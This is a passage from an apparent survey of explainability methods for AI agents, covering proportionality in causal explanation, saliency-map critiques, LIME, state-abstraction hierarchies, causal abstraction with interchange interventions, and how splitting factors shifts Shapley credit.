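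| Pigeon | Car | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet, or cyan | All ten cells return a signal, or none does | Leaves out every case in between |
| Red, or not red | At least three cells return a signal, or fewer | Leaves out other causes of the same action |
| Red, food, tickling or brain stimulation, or none of these | Obstacle, red light or stop button, or none of these | Doesn't show which cause was present |

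The scarlet-or-cyan and red-or-not-red variables both satisfy the rule, because the pigeon pecks at one value of each and not at the other, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Requiring the variable to cover all the circumstances that would produce or prevent the effect would rule out scarlet-or-cyan, but it would also favour the long list in the last row, which covers more circumstances than "red" does. By the same standard, the best explanation of a fall in the number of rabbits would be that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the burrows, rather than just that there were more foxes.

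Franklin-Hall also considers a preference for stable causes, meaning those that depend on few background conditions. The long list is less stable than "red" because it depends on more conditions. Red causes pecking only in sufficient light, and food does so only if the pigeon can smell it. However, anyone can write these conditions into the variable, as "red in sufficient light, or food with enough moving air, or …". The new variable covers every cause of pecking and depends on no background conditions, but citing it amounts to saying that the pigeon was in a situation in which it pecks, which is as empty as the factor "a state in which the car brakes". She concludes that the theory needs a further limit on variables, based either on which properties are natural or on human interests, such as what people can manipulate.

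Woodward accepts the scarlet-or-cyan example and replaces his rule. His new rule is to compare the explanations people can actually produce and prefer those that show more fully what the effect depends on. "Red" is better than scarlet-or-cyan because it also covers the other colours. He also no longer requires every change in the cause to change the effect. Shapiro and Sober had pointed out that a variable can cause another even if two of its values, such as 3 and 22, produce the same result.

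He answers that the long list combines variables that should be separate. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon without changing the colour of the target, and a blindfold blocks the effect of the colour but not of the tickling. To represent these facts, a model needs separate variables for colour and tickling, each with its own arrow to pecking. A model of the car should likewise have separate variables for obstacles, traffic lights and the stop button.

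Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives a different answer. He thinks the purpose of an explanation is to identify changes that would have prevented the outcome. The "red" explanation contains everything that scarlet-or-cyan does and more. But unlike the "red" explanation, the long list doesn't show that changing the colour alone would have stopped the pigeon from pecking, because someone may also have tickled it. Blanchard therefore counts broader coverage as an advantage only if the added cases are alternatives to those already covered, as other colours are. Tickling is not an alternative to a red target, because both can happen at once.

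He also argues that the long list is worse because it suggests changes that would have made no difference, such as not tickling a pigeon when nobody had tickled it. A passenger who hears that the car braked "because of an obstacle, a red light or the stop button" has the same difficulty, since she can't tell which of them would have to be absent for the car not to brake.

Blanchard's principle needs adjusting when several causes are present, such as an obstacle and a red light. He solves this by changing the other condition first and then testing the cause, as one does with a witness set.

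Both replies explain what is wrong with artificial factors, but they do less to show that factors are better than raw inputs. Woodward's main idea here is conditional irrelevance. Once we fix whether the target is red, its shade makes no difference to pecking. Likewise, once we fix that at least three cells return a signal, it makes no difference which ones do. An explanation that uses the factor therefore leaves out nothing that matters for the effect being explained. It may still leave out something that matters for another effect, such as how hard the car brakes, if that depends on the number of signals.

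But a complete list of shades, with the pigeon's response to each, meets Woodward's new rule just as well, so the rule allows the coarser variable "red" but doesn't require it. Blanchard isn't entirely convinced and would like to keep a preference for "red" over the complete list. If Woodward is right, proportionality shows only that a factor can be as good as the raw inputs.

Woodward uses the coarser variable anyway because an explanation has to be something people can produce. In the mid-1950s, the physicist Richard Feynman said he didn't understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the fundamental theory that governs the electrons involved. It may have been possible in principle to derive superconductivity from that theory, but nobody had done it. For the same reason, a printout of a car's network weights doesn't explain why the car changed lanes.

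Philosophers still disagree about how to define proportionality. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) notes that many authors find the notion problematic or ill-defined.

### Possible scenes and impossible images

Analysts who test causes by changing raw inputs can create unrealistic inputs. Suppose the ten lidar cells form a row and an object covers neighbouring cells. Switching off eight cells usually leaves a pattern that no single object would produce, because only nine of the 45 possible pairs of remaining cells are neighbours. Removing the truck from the scene instead produces an input that the car could receive on an ordinary day.

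The same problem affects saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. Some methods compute how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Others blur a small region, or cover an object with the background colour, and measure how much the output changes. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used these maps to explain agents that play Atari games.

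In a video game, the program keeps track of a game state, such as the positions of objects and the score, and draws the pixels from it. The agent's network receives only the pixels. Blurring a patch changes the image after the program has drawn it, which can produce an image the program would never draw. Training doesn't determine how the network should respond to such an image, so its response may reveal little about how it normally plays.

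Atrey and colleagues first surveyed 90 papers, 11 of which used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Of these claims, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

They then tested three hypotheses of their own by changing the game state and letting the program draw the new image. To make the hypotheses testable, they gave each the same form: a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour.

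In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and good players open a tunnel so the ball can reach the top. A saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the tunnel should stay salient when the whole pattern of bricks moves sideways. Instead, it became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original saliency pattern.

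In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues repeatedly reset the displayed score, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27.

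Over 1,000 frames of Amidar, the researchers found no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency. Enemies had seemed more salient when they were close, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. One of the five enemies showed a weak correlation in the expected direction (−0.28), but it almost disappeared (−0.03) when the researchers changed the enemies' positions.

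Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for explaining behaviour. The results support this, although the study covered only two games and one type of agent. The Breakout test also measured the saliency map rather than the agent's aim. It shows that a highlighted tunnel is poor evidence that the agent is aiming at tunnels, but the agent may still aim at some of them.

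In the Amidar tests, maps that cover whole objects did no better than pixel-based maps. Dividing an image into objects is therefore not enough if the analyst still tests the objects by painting over pixels.

In later work, the explanation includes changes to objects, as in the Pong test that hides the opponent and the AXIS simulations that remove a vehicle. These methods need a simulator, because removing a truck from a real camera image means painting in the road behind it, which is another edit to pixels.

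Changing factors can also produce unrealistic states. No game of Amidar starts with 3,000 points and counts down, and the repair robot will never find a repair point at (5,2). The image of such a state is drawn correctly, but the agent may be as unprepared for it as for a blurred patch. Factors still have an advantage because someone who knows the game can usually recognise an impossible state, whereas it is much harder to tell which blurred images a network can handle.

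Changing an object can also alter more than the analyst intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, a term from research on causal models. If removing the truck reveals a stopped car behind it, the agent may brake for the same reason as before.

### Few causes and a contrast

Tim Miller's 2019 review of research on how people explain things to each other is the usual source for the argument about human readers. People who ask why something happened have an alternative (a foil) in mind, and they expect one or two causes selected from many. A passenger who asks why the car braked instead of driving on can get the answer "there was an obstacle". In terms of lidar cells, the same question has 45 equally short answers, each naming eight cells. All the cells have the same responsibility score, so the scores can't be used to select a few of them.

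People also tend to leave out details about a cause. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* points out that they often say smoking causes lung cancer without specifying how much smoking.

An influential method for explaining classifiers builds these limits into its design. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that no user can follow hundreds or thousands of features, even if the weight of each is available for inspection. They therefore separate the features a model uses from the units in which their method, LIME, explains it. These units are the presence or absence of words in a text, or of patches of similar pixels in an image. LIME hides random selections of them, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model h to the results. If f is the original model, LIME chooses

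$$h^* = \arg\min_h \big( L(f,h) + \Omega(h) \big)$$

where L measures how badly h matches f for inputs close to the one in question, and Ω measures how complex h is. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues set a maximum number of units, such as ten patches for an image.

The formula explicitly balances an explanation's simplicity against how well it matches the model, since a simpler explanation may match less well. LIME also shows that the argument from human limits is separate from the argument about realistic inputs. Its patches are large enough for a person to recognise, but covering them in grey produces unrealistic images.

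The argument from human limits is also about whether explanations are useful, not whether they are faithful. People may prefer a few causes even when an agent's decision had many. The argument supports short explanations more directly than it supports any particular set of factors, because a badly chosen factor can be just as short as a good one.

### Faults that only the raw inputs reveal

Suppose cell 7 of the lidar breaks and constantly returns a signal. An object that covers only two other cells now makes the car brake. The explanation over factors is that there was an obstacle ahead, with a responsibility of 1. This is faithful to the decision, and a passenger has no reason to doubt it. But an engineer can see from the raw record that cell 7 returns a signal even on an empty road.

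In this case, exactly three cells return a signal, so each has a responsibility of 1, including the broken one, and the raw causes are not diluted. The dilution argument is therefore weakest near the threshold, where a single faulty sensor can change the decision.

A cell can also fail by never returning a signal. If a post covers that cell and two others, the car receives two signals and doesn't brake. The explanation given is that there was no obstacle, and nothing in the factors would lead an engineer to the dead cell.

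Deliberate attacks have a similar effect. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a network misread a scene, for example by missing a stop sign. Atrey and colleagues classify adversarial noise as a change that affects pixels but not the game state or any concept. If the factors describe the true scene, the noise doesn't change them, so they can't explain why the agent acts differently. If they come from the agent's own perception, the factor "stop sign" changes to false, but the explanation doesn't include the cause of that change.

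An engineer can extend the explanation by treating the factor as an effect and the raw inputs as its causes. For an agent that decides over factors, the full explanation is that the car drove on because it detected no stop sign, and it detected no stop sign because of the patch. This works for a single fault, but the explanation may again be diluted if the factor depends on thousands of pixels.

Factors can also miss a cause that their designer didn't think was relevant. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time. LIME showed that the classifier relied partly on the word "Posting" in the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME could detect this reliance because it used every word in the text as a unit. A designer who had chosen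 factors such as "mentions God" or "mentions the church" would probably have left out the headers.

The score in Amidar is another example. Someone listing factors for that game might include the player, the enemies and the passages still to cover, but not the displayed score. Yet a saliency map drew attention to the score, and changing it made the agent play worse. In Pong, by contrast, the decision trees over factors revealed the agent's reliance on the opponent, and the saliency maps didn't.

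Some faults are hard to see in either form. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No explanation based on the presence or absence of patches can express this, because the tone belongs to the whole image. The pixel colour values contain the tone, but an analyst would still have to think of comparing images by it.

### Goals and sequences of actions

Pixels and factors of the current state don't show what an action is for. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview from the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Baier, Keane and colleagues trace this gap to the history of the field. Much early work on explanation dealt with classifiers, which make one decision at a time. An agent, by contrast, makes a series of decisions, each of which depends on earlier ones and on what may happen later.

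Researchers can apply methods designed for classifiers to an agent's network to find the features that influenced an action. Baier and colleagues object that this doesn't show how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. They propose framing such problems at the level of sequential decision-making, where the things to explain include goals, plans and possible futures.

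The same argument applies to named factors as well as pixels. "The right lane was empty" explains what made the lane change possible, but not that the car was trying to reach an exit. Planning researchers have long had ways to connect an action to its purpose. One is the causal link, which records that one action in a plan creates a condition that a later action needs. Here, moving right puts the car in the lane it needs to be in to take the exit.

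Baier and colleagues report no experiment comparing goal-based with feature-based explanations, and they don't claim that goals are better for every question. Their examples suggest that different questions need different levels of explanation. They mention robots that can switch between explaining a task and explaining a movement. They also list as an open question how to account for events that an agent's model didn't capture. A broken lidar cell is such an event if the car's model doesn't include sensor failures, and describing the car's goals would not reveal it.

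## When an explanation over factors is faithful to the agent

Every explanation over factors leaves out most of the raw input, including faults such as a broken lidar cell. It can still be faithful if the omitted detail makes no difference to what the agent does. The basic condition is that the agent acts alike in any two raw states that share an abstract state:

$$g(x_1) = g(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(x_1) = \pi(x_2)$$

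A planner whose only input is the abstract state meets this condition automatically, but an agent that acts on pixels meets it only if the factors capture everything the agent responds to.

### The prediction ceiling

Where the condition fails, there is a limit to how well any account over the factors can predict the agent's actions. Such an account has to treat all raw states with the same factor values alike, so it does best by predicting the most common action among them. If z stands for an abstract state, the highest possible accuracy is

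$$\text{ceiling} = \sum_z P(z)\, \max_a P(a \mid z)$$

Suppose a vehicle is close ahead 60% of the time, and the car brakes in 90% of those moments. In the other 40%, the car keeps its speed 70% of the time and brakes otherwise. An explanation that uses only whether a vehicle is close ahead can correctly predict at most 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82 of the car's actions. The remaining 18% depend on something the factor doesn't record, or on chance if the policy is random. Adding another factor might make them predictable, but a better method of explanation using the same factor can't.

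The 82% ceiling means little without a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common action. This car brakes 66% of the time, so always guessing "brake" is right 66% of the time, and knowing the factor adds 16 percentage points. If braking were the most common action in both abstract states, with the same shares of 90% and 70%, always guessing "brake" would be right 82% of the time, and knowing the factor would not improve accuracy.

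Small samples make the ceiling look too high. Ten yes-or-no factors define 1,024 abstract states, so in a record of a thousand moments, many may occur only once. When a state occurs once, its most common action has a share of 100%, whatever the agent would do there next time. An analyst can reduce this error by finding each state's most common action in one set of records and testing those actions on another.

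Even if a set of factors can predict an agent's actions accurately, the agent may not use those factors. The Pong agent based its moves on the position of the opponent's paddle, but the height of the ball would have predicted them almost as well, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball.

Few useful factors reach a ceiling of exactly 100% for an agent that acts on pixels. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) addresses a similar problem in planning. It notes that exact abstractions group only fully identical situations, so they help little where no two situations are exactly alike, and it studies approximate abstractions instead. The ceiling likewise makes the basic condition a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend for faithfulness in general.

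### What finer abstractions preserve

For an agent without randomness, an abstraction with one abstract state for each action always reaches 100% fidelity, even though its factors are uninformative, such as "situations in which the agent brakes". This abstraction is the coarsest that meets the basic condition, since any other that meets it only divides these groups further. A good explanation therefore has to preserve more than the action.

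In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman sorted earlier abstractions of Markov decision processes by what they preserve. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises this hierarchy. The table runs from coarse to fine. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it.

| Abstraction | What states in the same group have in common |
|---|---|
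| π* | A best action |
| a* | A best action and its value |
| Q* | The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards |
| Q^π | The value of every action under every policy |
| Model | The reward of every action and its probability of leading to each group |

Dean and Givan's homogeneous blocks, with equal rewards, belong in the last row. To see what the other rows preserve, suppose a car faces one of four situations, and braking is best in all of them.

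| Situation | Value of braking | Value of driving on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead | −2 | −100 |
| Deer ahead | −2 | −100 |
| Cardboard box ahead | −2 | −10 |
| Red light | −5 | −50 |

The π* abstraction puts the pedestrian, deer, box and red light in one group. The a* abstraction separates the red light, where braking has a different value. The Q* abstraction also separates the box, because hitting a box is less bad than hitting a pedestrian. The model abstraction may also separate the deer from the pedestrian, since they tend to move differently after the car has stopped.

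A passenger who asks why the car didn't drive on needs at least the Q* groups, because the coarser ones don't preserve the value of driving on. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a small grid world with four state variables: two for position, a colour and a counter. The agent can raise the colour, for a penalty that depends on the current colour, or raise the counter, for a fixed penalty. Neither action helps it reach its goal. Their algorithm keeps the position and the colour under Q*, only the position under a*, and only one coordinate under π*. The colour never affects what the agent should do, but it affects the penalty for raising it, so someone who asks "why not raise the colour?" needs to know the current colour.

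The results on planning also suggest that grouping states by best action discards too much. Walsh and colleagues report that an agent can plan with any of the four finer abstractions and get a policy that is optimal in the original process. With π*, which groups states by best action, the policy can be suboptimal because the groups preserve which action is best but not the information needed to work that out.

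This hierarchy describes the task rather than the agent, so its abstractions may not give faithful explanations. An agent that hasn't learned the best policy may act differently in two states that share a best action. Even the model abstraction doesn't guarantee the basic condition. Suppose a network brakes for white trucks but not for red ones. A truck's colour changes neither the rewards nor what happens next, so the model abstraction groups the two states together even though the agent acts differently in them. An analyst should therefore start from the agent's own policy. If the agent computes values for its actions, the analyst can group states by those values instead of the optimal ones.

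### Ambiguous interventions

A causal explanation has to predict the agent's actions, and it also implies what the agent would have done if a factor had been different. But when a factor summarises several raw values, different changes to those values can give the factor the same new value.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use cholesterol to illustrate the problem. In their hypothetical population, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Total cholesterol is "medium" if one of the two is high and the other is low. The probability of heart disease is 80% if a doctor brings total cholesterol to medium with high LDL, but 10% if the doctor does it with high HDL. The rate in the whole population works out to about 48%, so setting total cholesterol to medium could raise or lower the risk.

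Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to describe the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium. One can report the whole range of effects, average them using assumed probabilities for each way of setting the total, or answer "can't tell". Reporting one possible effect as if it were the only one is misleading. They warn that a randomised trial would produce exactly this answer, because nothing in the trial would show that the result depended on how the doctors changed the total.

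Suppose a car brakes if the nearer of two vehicles is less than 20 metres away, and an analyst describes the scene by the mean gap. The gaps are 10 and 30 metres, so the car brakes, and the mean gap is 20. A mean of 30 metres could come from two gaps of 30, in which case the car wouldn't brake, or from gaps of 10 and 50, in which case it would. The claim that the car braked because the mean gap was 20 metres is therefore neither right nor wrong until someone specifies how the individual gaps would have changed.

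The factor "nearest gap" avoids this. Setting it to 25 metres stops the braking wherever the other vehicle is, provided that vehicle is at least 25 metres away. Spirtes and Scheines call an effect determinate if every way of setting the variable to a given value produces the same result. An effect can be determinate for one outcome and not for another. In a second version of their example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, but another disease still depends on HDL alone. Similarly, the nearest gap may determine whether the car brakes but not which lane it chooses, if that choice depends on both gaps.

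The prediction ceiling may not reveal this fault. If the two vehicles drove side by side in every recorded scene, the mean gap and the nearest gap would always be equal, and both would predict braking perfectly. The mean gap fails only when the vehicles are at different distances. To find such failures, an analyst can build several raw states with the same factor value, including unusual ones, and check whether the agent acts the same way in each.

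### Observational and causal groups

Instead of choosing factors and then testing them for ambiguity, one can try to derive the groups from data. Chalupka and colleagues do this for images in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), using two ways of dividing up all possible images. The observational partition groups images that predict the same probability of a behaviour. The causal partition groups images that would produce the same probability if an experimenter chose the image. With do(x) for choosing the image x, two images are in the same group if

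$$\text{observational:}\quad P(a \mid x_1) = P(a \mid x_2)$$

$$\text{causal:}\quad P(a \mid do(x_1)) = P(a \mid do(x_2))$$

The two can differ if something outside the image also affects the behaviour. Suppose a car brakes if its camera shows an obstacle or a wheel sensor detects slipping. It rains half the time, and the camera image shows drops on the lens whenever it rains. The wheels slip 20% of the time when it rains and never in dry weather.

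| Image | Braking when the image occurs | Braking when an experimenter supplies the image |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 100% | 100% |
| No obstacle, drops on the lens | 20% | 10% |
| No obstacle, clear lens | 0% | 10% |

The records divide the images into three groups, because drops on the lens predict slipping. But adding drops to an image doesn't make the wheels slip, so in the experiment obstacle-free images lead to braking 10% of the time with or without drops, which is the overall rate of slipping. The causal partition therefore has only two groups, "obstacle" and "no obstacle". An explanation that cites the drops would present a sign of slipping as a cause of braking.

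Chalupka and colleagues prove that the causal partition is almost always a coarser version of the observational one. An analyst can therefore group images by what they predict, run an experiment on one image from each group, and merge the groups that have the same effect. In the example, this takes three experiments instead of one for every possible image. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) generalises the theorem and gives the same merging procedure. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends it to continuous variables by binning their values.

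"Almost always" means that exceptions require exact coincidences between probabilities. These may be rare in nature, but an engineered agent can easily produce them. Suppose the same car also drives on sheet ice, where its wheels always slip. It then brakes in 100% of scenes with ice and 100% of scenes with an obstacle, so the observational partition puts both kinds of image in one group. But if an experimenter supplies an image of ice on a dry road, the car drives on. An analyst who tested one image from the group would draw the wrong conclusion about the other kind. If the wheels slipped on only 99% of icy roads, the theorem would apply again, but detecting the difference would take many records.

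The method can also produce the empty abstraction. If an agent is deterministic and the raw state contains everything it receives, the causal partition for braking simply divides situations into those in which the agent brakes and those in which it doesn't. Explaining how the agent reaches its decision requires several factors and an account of how they combine.

### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction sets a condition for such an account. It compares a detailed causal model L, such as a neural network with a variable for every unit, with a simpler model H over named factors. It needs a function τ that translates states of L into states of H, and a function ω that does the same for interventions. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it, the two models must satisfy

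$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention i that ω translates. L_i is the detailed model after the intervention, and Run gives the values that all its variables then take. One can intervene on the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the simple model, and both routes must lead to the same state.

The mean gap fails this condition. Setting the gaps to 30 and 30 or to 10 and 50 translates to "mean gap = 30" either way, but the detailed model stops braking only in the first case, so no braking rule in the simple model can match both. A model with two factors, "first vehicle within 20 metres" and "second vehicle within 20 metres", passes if it has the car brake when either is true.

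Beckers and Halpern developed several versions of the idea in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). They connect it to explainable AI, where the problem is often that a complete causal model exists but is too complicated for people to understand. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes the general condition above as arguably too flexible. Constructive abstraction, the version Beckers and Halpern consider cleanest, is stricter. It divides the detailed variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each factor plus an optional group for leftovers, and computes each factor only from its own group.

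Geiger and colleagues show how this works with a small, hand-built network. It classifies two pairs of inputs as alike if both pairs are "same" or both are "different". For the first pair, one unit computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with 0. The two units have equal values only if the inputs are equal, so together they correspond to the factor "the first pair is the same". Two other units do this for the second pair.

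Causal abstraction checks whether a simple model is consistent with the detailed one, but a consistent model isn't necessarily a good explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, although not a very useful one. At the other extreme, a model with the single factor "a situation in which the car brakes" also passes this check. Philosophers working on proportionality try to determine which level between these extremes makes the best explanation.

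### The swap test

Researchers can't try every intervention on a real network, so they test proposed factors by swapping parts of the network's internal activity. This method is common in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms a network's internal parts run. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes causal abstraction theory as a foundation for the field, partly to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about networks.

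Suppose an analyst thinks that a network trained on pixels changes lanes if the right lane is empty and a collision is near, and believes that certain units represent the lane. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a base image in which the lane is occupied and a collision is near. The car stays.
2. Choose a source image in which the lane is empty and no collision is near. The car stays here too.
3. Run the network on the source image and record the lane units. Then run it on the base image, but replace the values of those units with the recorded ones.
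4. Compare the action with the one the proposed model predicts. An empty lane and a near collision should make the car change lanes.

Neither original image leads to a lane change, so copying the source's action can't produce the right answer. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps in which the network does what the proposed model predicts. The test needs no edited images, because the swapped values come from the network's activity on real inputs.

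A network often spreads a factor over many units that also represent other things. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network for which researchers found no groups of units that matched the two "same" factors. They did find them after rotating the space of activations, which replaces each unit's value with a weighted sum of several. The swap test therefore usually includes a reversible alignment map m. If h stands for the activations of a layer, the swapped activations are

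$$h' = m^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(m(h_{\text{base}}),\, m(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

Here a "swap" replaces the coordinates assigned to the factor and leaves the others unchanged. In distributed alignment search, researchers train the map m so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted output. Because the map is fitted to pass the test, its flexibility matters.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

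Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, the test is nearly empty. Any algorithm for a task can then count as an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts or digital images can
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
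- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output
- the network is large enough, and suitably ordered, to match the steps of the algorithm
- the network gives the right answers to the task

Roughly, each activation pattern identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can decode the input, compute what the algorithm would compute, and, after a swap, set the activations to values that produce the required output. In that case, the map rather than the network implements the algorithm.

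The experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested swaps in a small three-layer network on the task with two pairs. With rotation-like linear maps, the scores for two of the proposed algorithms fell substantially in the last layer, as if the factors were no longer accessible there. This drop disappeared with flexible maps. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

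Another task used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The model reads a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one factor, the order in which the names appear. Only the larger models had learned the task, but a flexible map matched the algorithm to models of every size, scoring 100% even on models with random weights. During the training of the largest model, a flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start, while a linear map scored well only as the model learned the task.

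These results make a high score from a flexible map poor evidence about a network, but they don't show that every such map can be learned. One of the algorithms for the task with two pairs copies the first input and uses it later. Its score stayed near 50% with every map, about chance for a yes-or-no question. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their maps having too little capacity.

### Replies and remaining safeguards

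Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They think a map that allows perfect control of a network shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but not that citing the algorithm explains much. In their view, a good explanation should predict what a system will do in untested cases. For example, if a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces is really judging "same" and "different", she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A map that only fits the tested cases gives no reason to expect that it will hold in new ones.

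There is some evidence for this view. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored low. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and co-authors, who used linear maps to locate causal variables and could then better predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency. For the car, an analyst could use daytime scenes to find a map for "right lane empty" and then test it on night scenes.

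Geiger and colleagues also reply, less convincingly, that Sutter's team couldn't learn the required interventions even with multi-layered reversible networks. This seems to apply only to the algorithm that copies the first input, since the same kind of map scored nearly perfectly for the other algorithms.

The theorem does not apply if the test is restricted to linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues suggest this restriction when there is reason to think the network represents the factors linearly. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear maps can also mislead. This can happen because a linear map can combine a direction that only encodes information about the input with another that controls the output.

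Suppose one unit in a car's network is −2 under a clear sky and 2 under clouds, but nothing in the network uses it. Another unit makes the car brake when it is above 0, and it is −1 under both skies. An analyst uses a map whose first coordinate lies along the diagonal between the two units. While the network processes a clear image, the analyst replaces that coordinate's value with its value from a cloudy image. This raises the sum of the two units by 4, split equally between them. The braking unit goes from −1 to 1, and the car brakes, as if clouds caused braking. In this simple case, ordinary runs reveal the mistake, because the car doesn't brake under real clouds. *Parasite Features* documents less obvious cases in language models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. It concludes that matching an algorithm's behaviour under interventions is necessary but not sufficient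 for a faithful account.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three partial safeguards: requiring each factor to have its own group of variables, penalising maps that assume away a causal influence, and intervening on several variables at once to find interactions that single changes miss. Researchers can also fix the map in advance. If a hand-written function computes "right lane empty" from the scene, and a simulator changes the lane, nobody has trained the map to make the agent appear to use that factor. The function may still describe the agent badly, but the test can then reveal this.

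### The planner and what it perceives

An explanation that passes all these tests may still be wrong about the world, as with the motorcycle that the abstraction map missed. If a car brakes because its detector mistakes a plastic bag for a pedestrian, the explanation "the car braked for a pedestrian" correctly describes the planner's decision, even though there was no pedestrian in the street.

The explanation fails because it uses the factor "a pedestrian is in the road", which doesn't meet the basic condition. This factor is false for both the bag and an empty road, yet the car brakes only for the bag. The factor "the detector reports a pedestrian" does meet the condition, because its value differs between the two cases and so does the planner's action.

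A high prediction ceiling can hide this difference. Suppose a pedestrian is in the road in 100 of 1,000 scenes, and the car brakes in 98 of them. It also brakes in 9 of the other 900, each time because of a bag. The true presence of a pedestrian then predicts the car's action in 98.9% of scenes. But if a passenger asked why the car braked each time it did, the answer "there was a pedestrian in the road" would be false 9 times out of 107, or about one in twelve.

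Whether the detector made a mistake depends on how one describes what it represents. Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for an internal state to represent something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses this information, and the state can be wrong. A factor defined as "pedestrian, or a bag of roughly this shape" would match the detector perfectly, so the detector would never be wrong about it. They suggest that "pedestrian" may explain more despite being less accurate, because it is simpler and may predict better in new cases, and because the larger system may treat the response to the bag as an error to correct.

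Removing the bag and overwriting the detector's report would each keep the car from braking, but they point to different fixes. If the planner responds correctly to pedestrians, the detector needs repair, and changing the planner's policy would be a mistake.

The wording of an explanation can distinguish what the agent detected from what was there. "The car braked because it detected a pedestrian" is true even if the object was a bag. "The car braked because a pedestrian was in the road" also makes a claim about the street, which the planner's factors can't confirm because they came from the same detector. Checking that claim takes separate evidence, such as a second sensor or a person reviewing the video.

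## How splitting or merging factors changes the explanation

A car may detect the vehicle ahead with two sensors, radar and lidar. An analyst can list a single factor, "vehicle", or a separate factor for each sensor's report. This choice doesn't affect what the car does, but it changes how much each factor seems to have mattered.

### One decision, two sets of factors

Suppose a car brakes if a vehicle is ahead and the road is wet, and a report from either of its two sensors is enough to establish that a vehicle is ahead. Both sensors report a vehicle and the road is wet, so the car brakes. To compute Shapley values, the analyst starts with every factor set to false and switches the factors to true one at a time, in each possible order. The factor that starts the braking in a given order gets a credit of 1 for that order.

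The factors "vehicle" and "wet" can be added in two orders, and braking always starts when the second is added. Each factor therefore has a Shapley value of 1/2. The factors "radar", "lidar" and "wet" can be added in six orders.

| Order | Factor that starts the braking |
|---|---|
| Radar, lidar, wet | Wet |
| Lidar, radar, wet | Wet |
| Radar, wet, lidar | Wet |
| Lidar, wet, radar | Wet |
| Wet, radar, lidar | Radar |
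| Wet, lidar, radar | Lidar |

The wet road now has a Shapley value of 4/6, or 2/3, and each sensor has 1/6. Even together, the sensors have only 1/3, although "vehicle" had 1/2. The wet road gains because it starts the braking in every order except those in which it comes first, and it comes first less often when there are more sensors. With k sensors, any one of which is enough, the values are

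$$\text{wet} = \frac{k}{k+1}, \qquad \text{each sensor} = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$$

With nine sensors, the wet road would get 90% of the credit and each sensor about 1%. Splitting a factor can also increase the total credit its parts receive. If the car braked only when both radar and lidar reported a vehicle, the wet road, radar and lidar would each get 1/3 of the credit, so the two sensors together would get 2/3.

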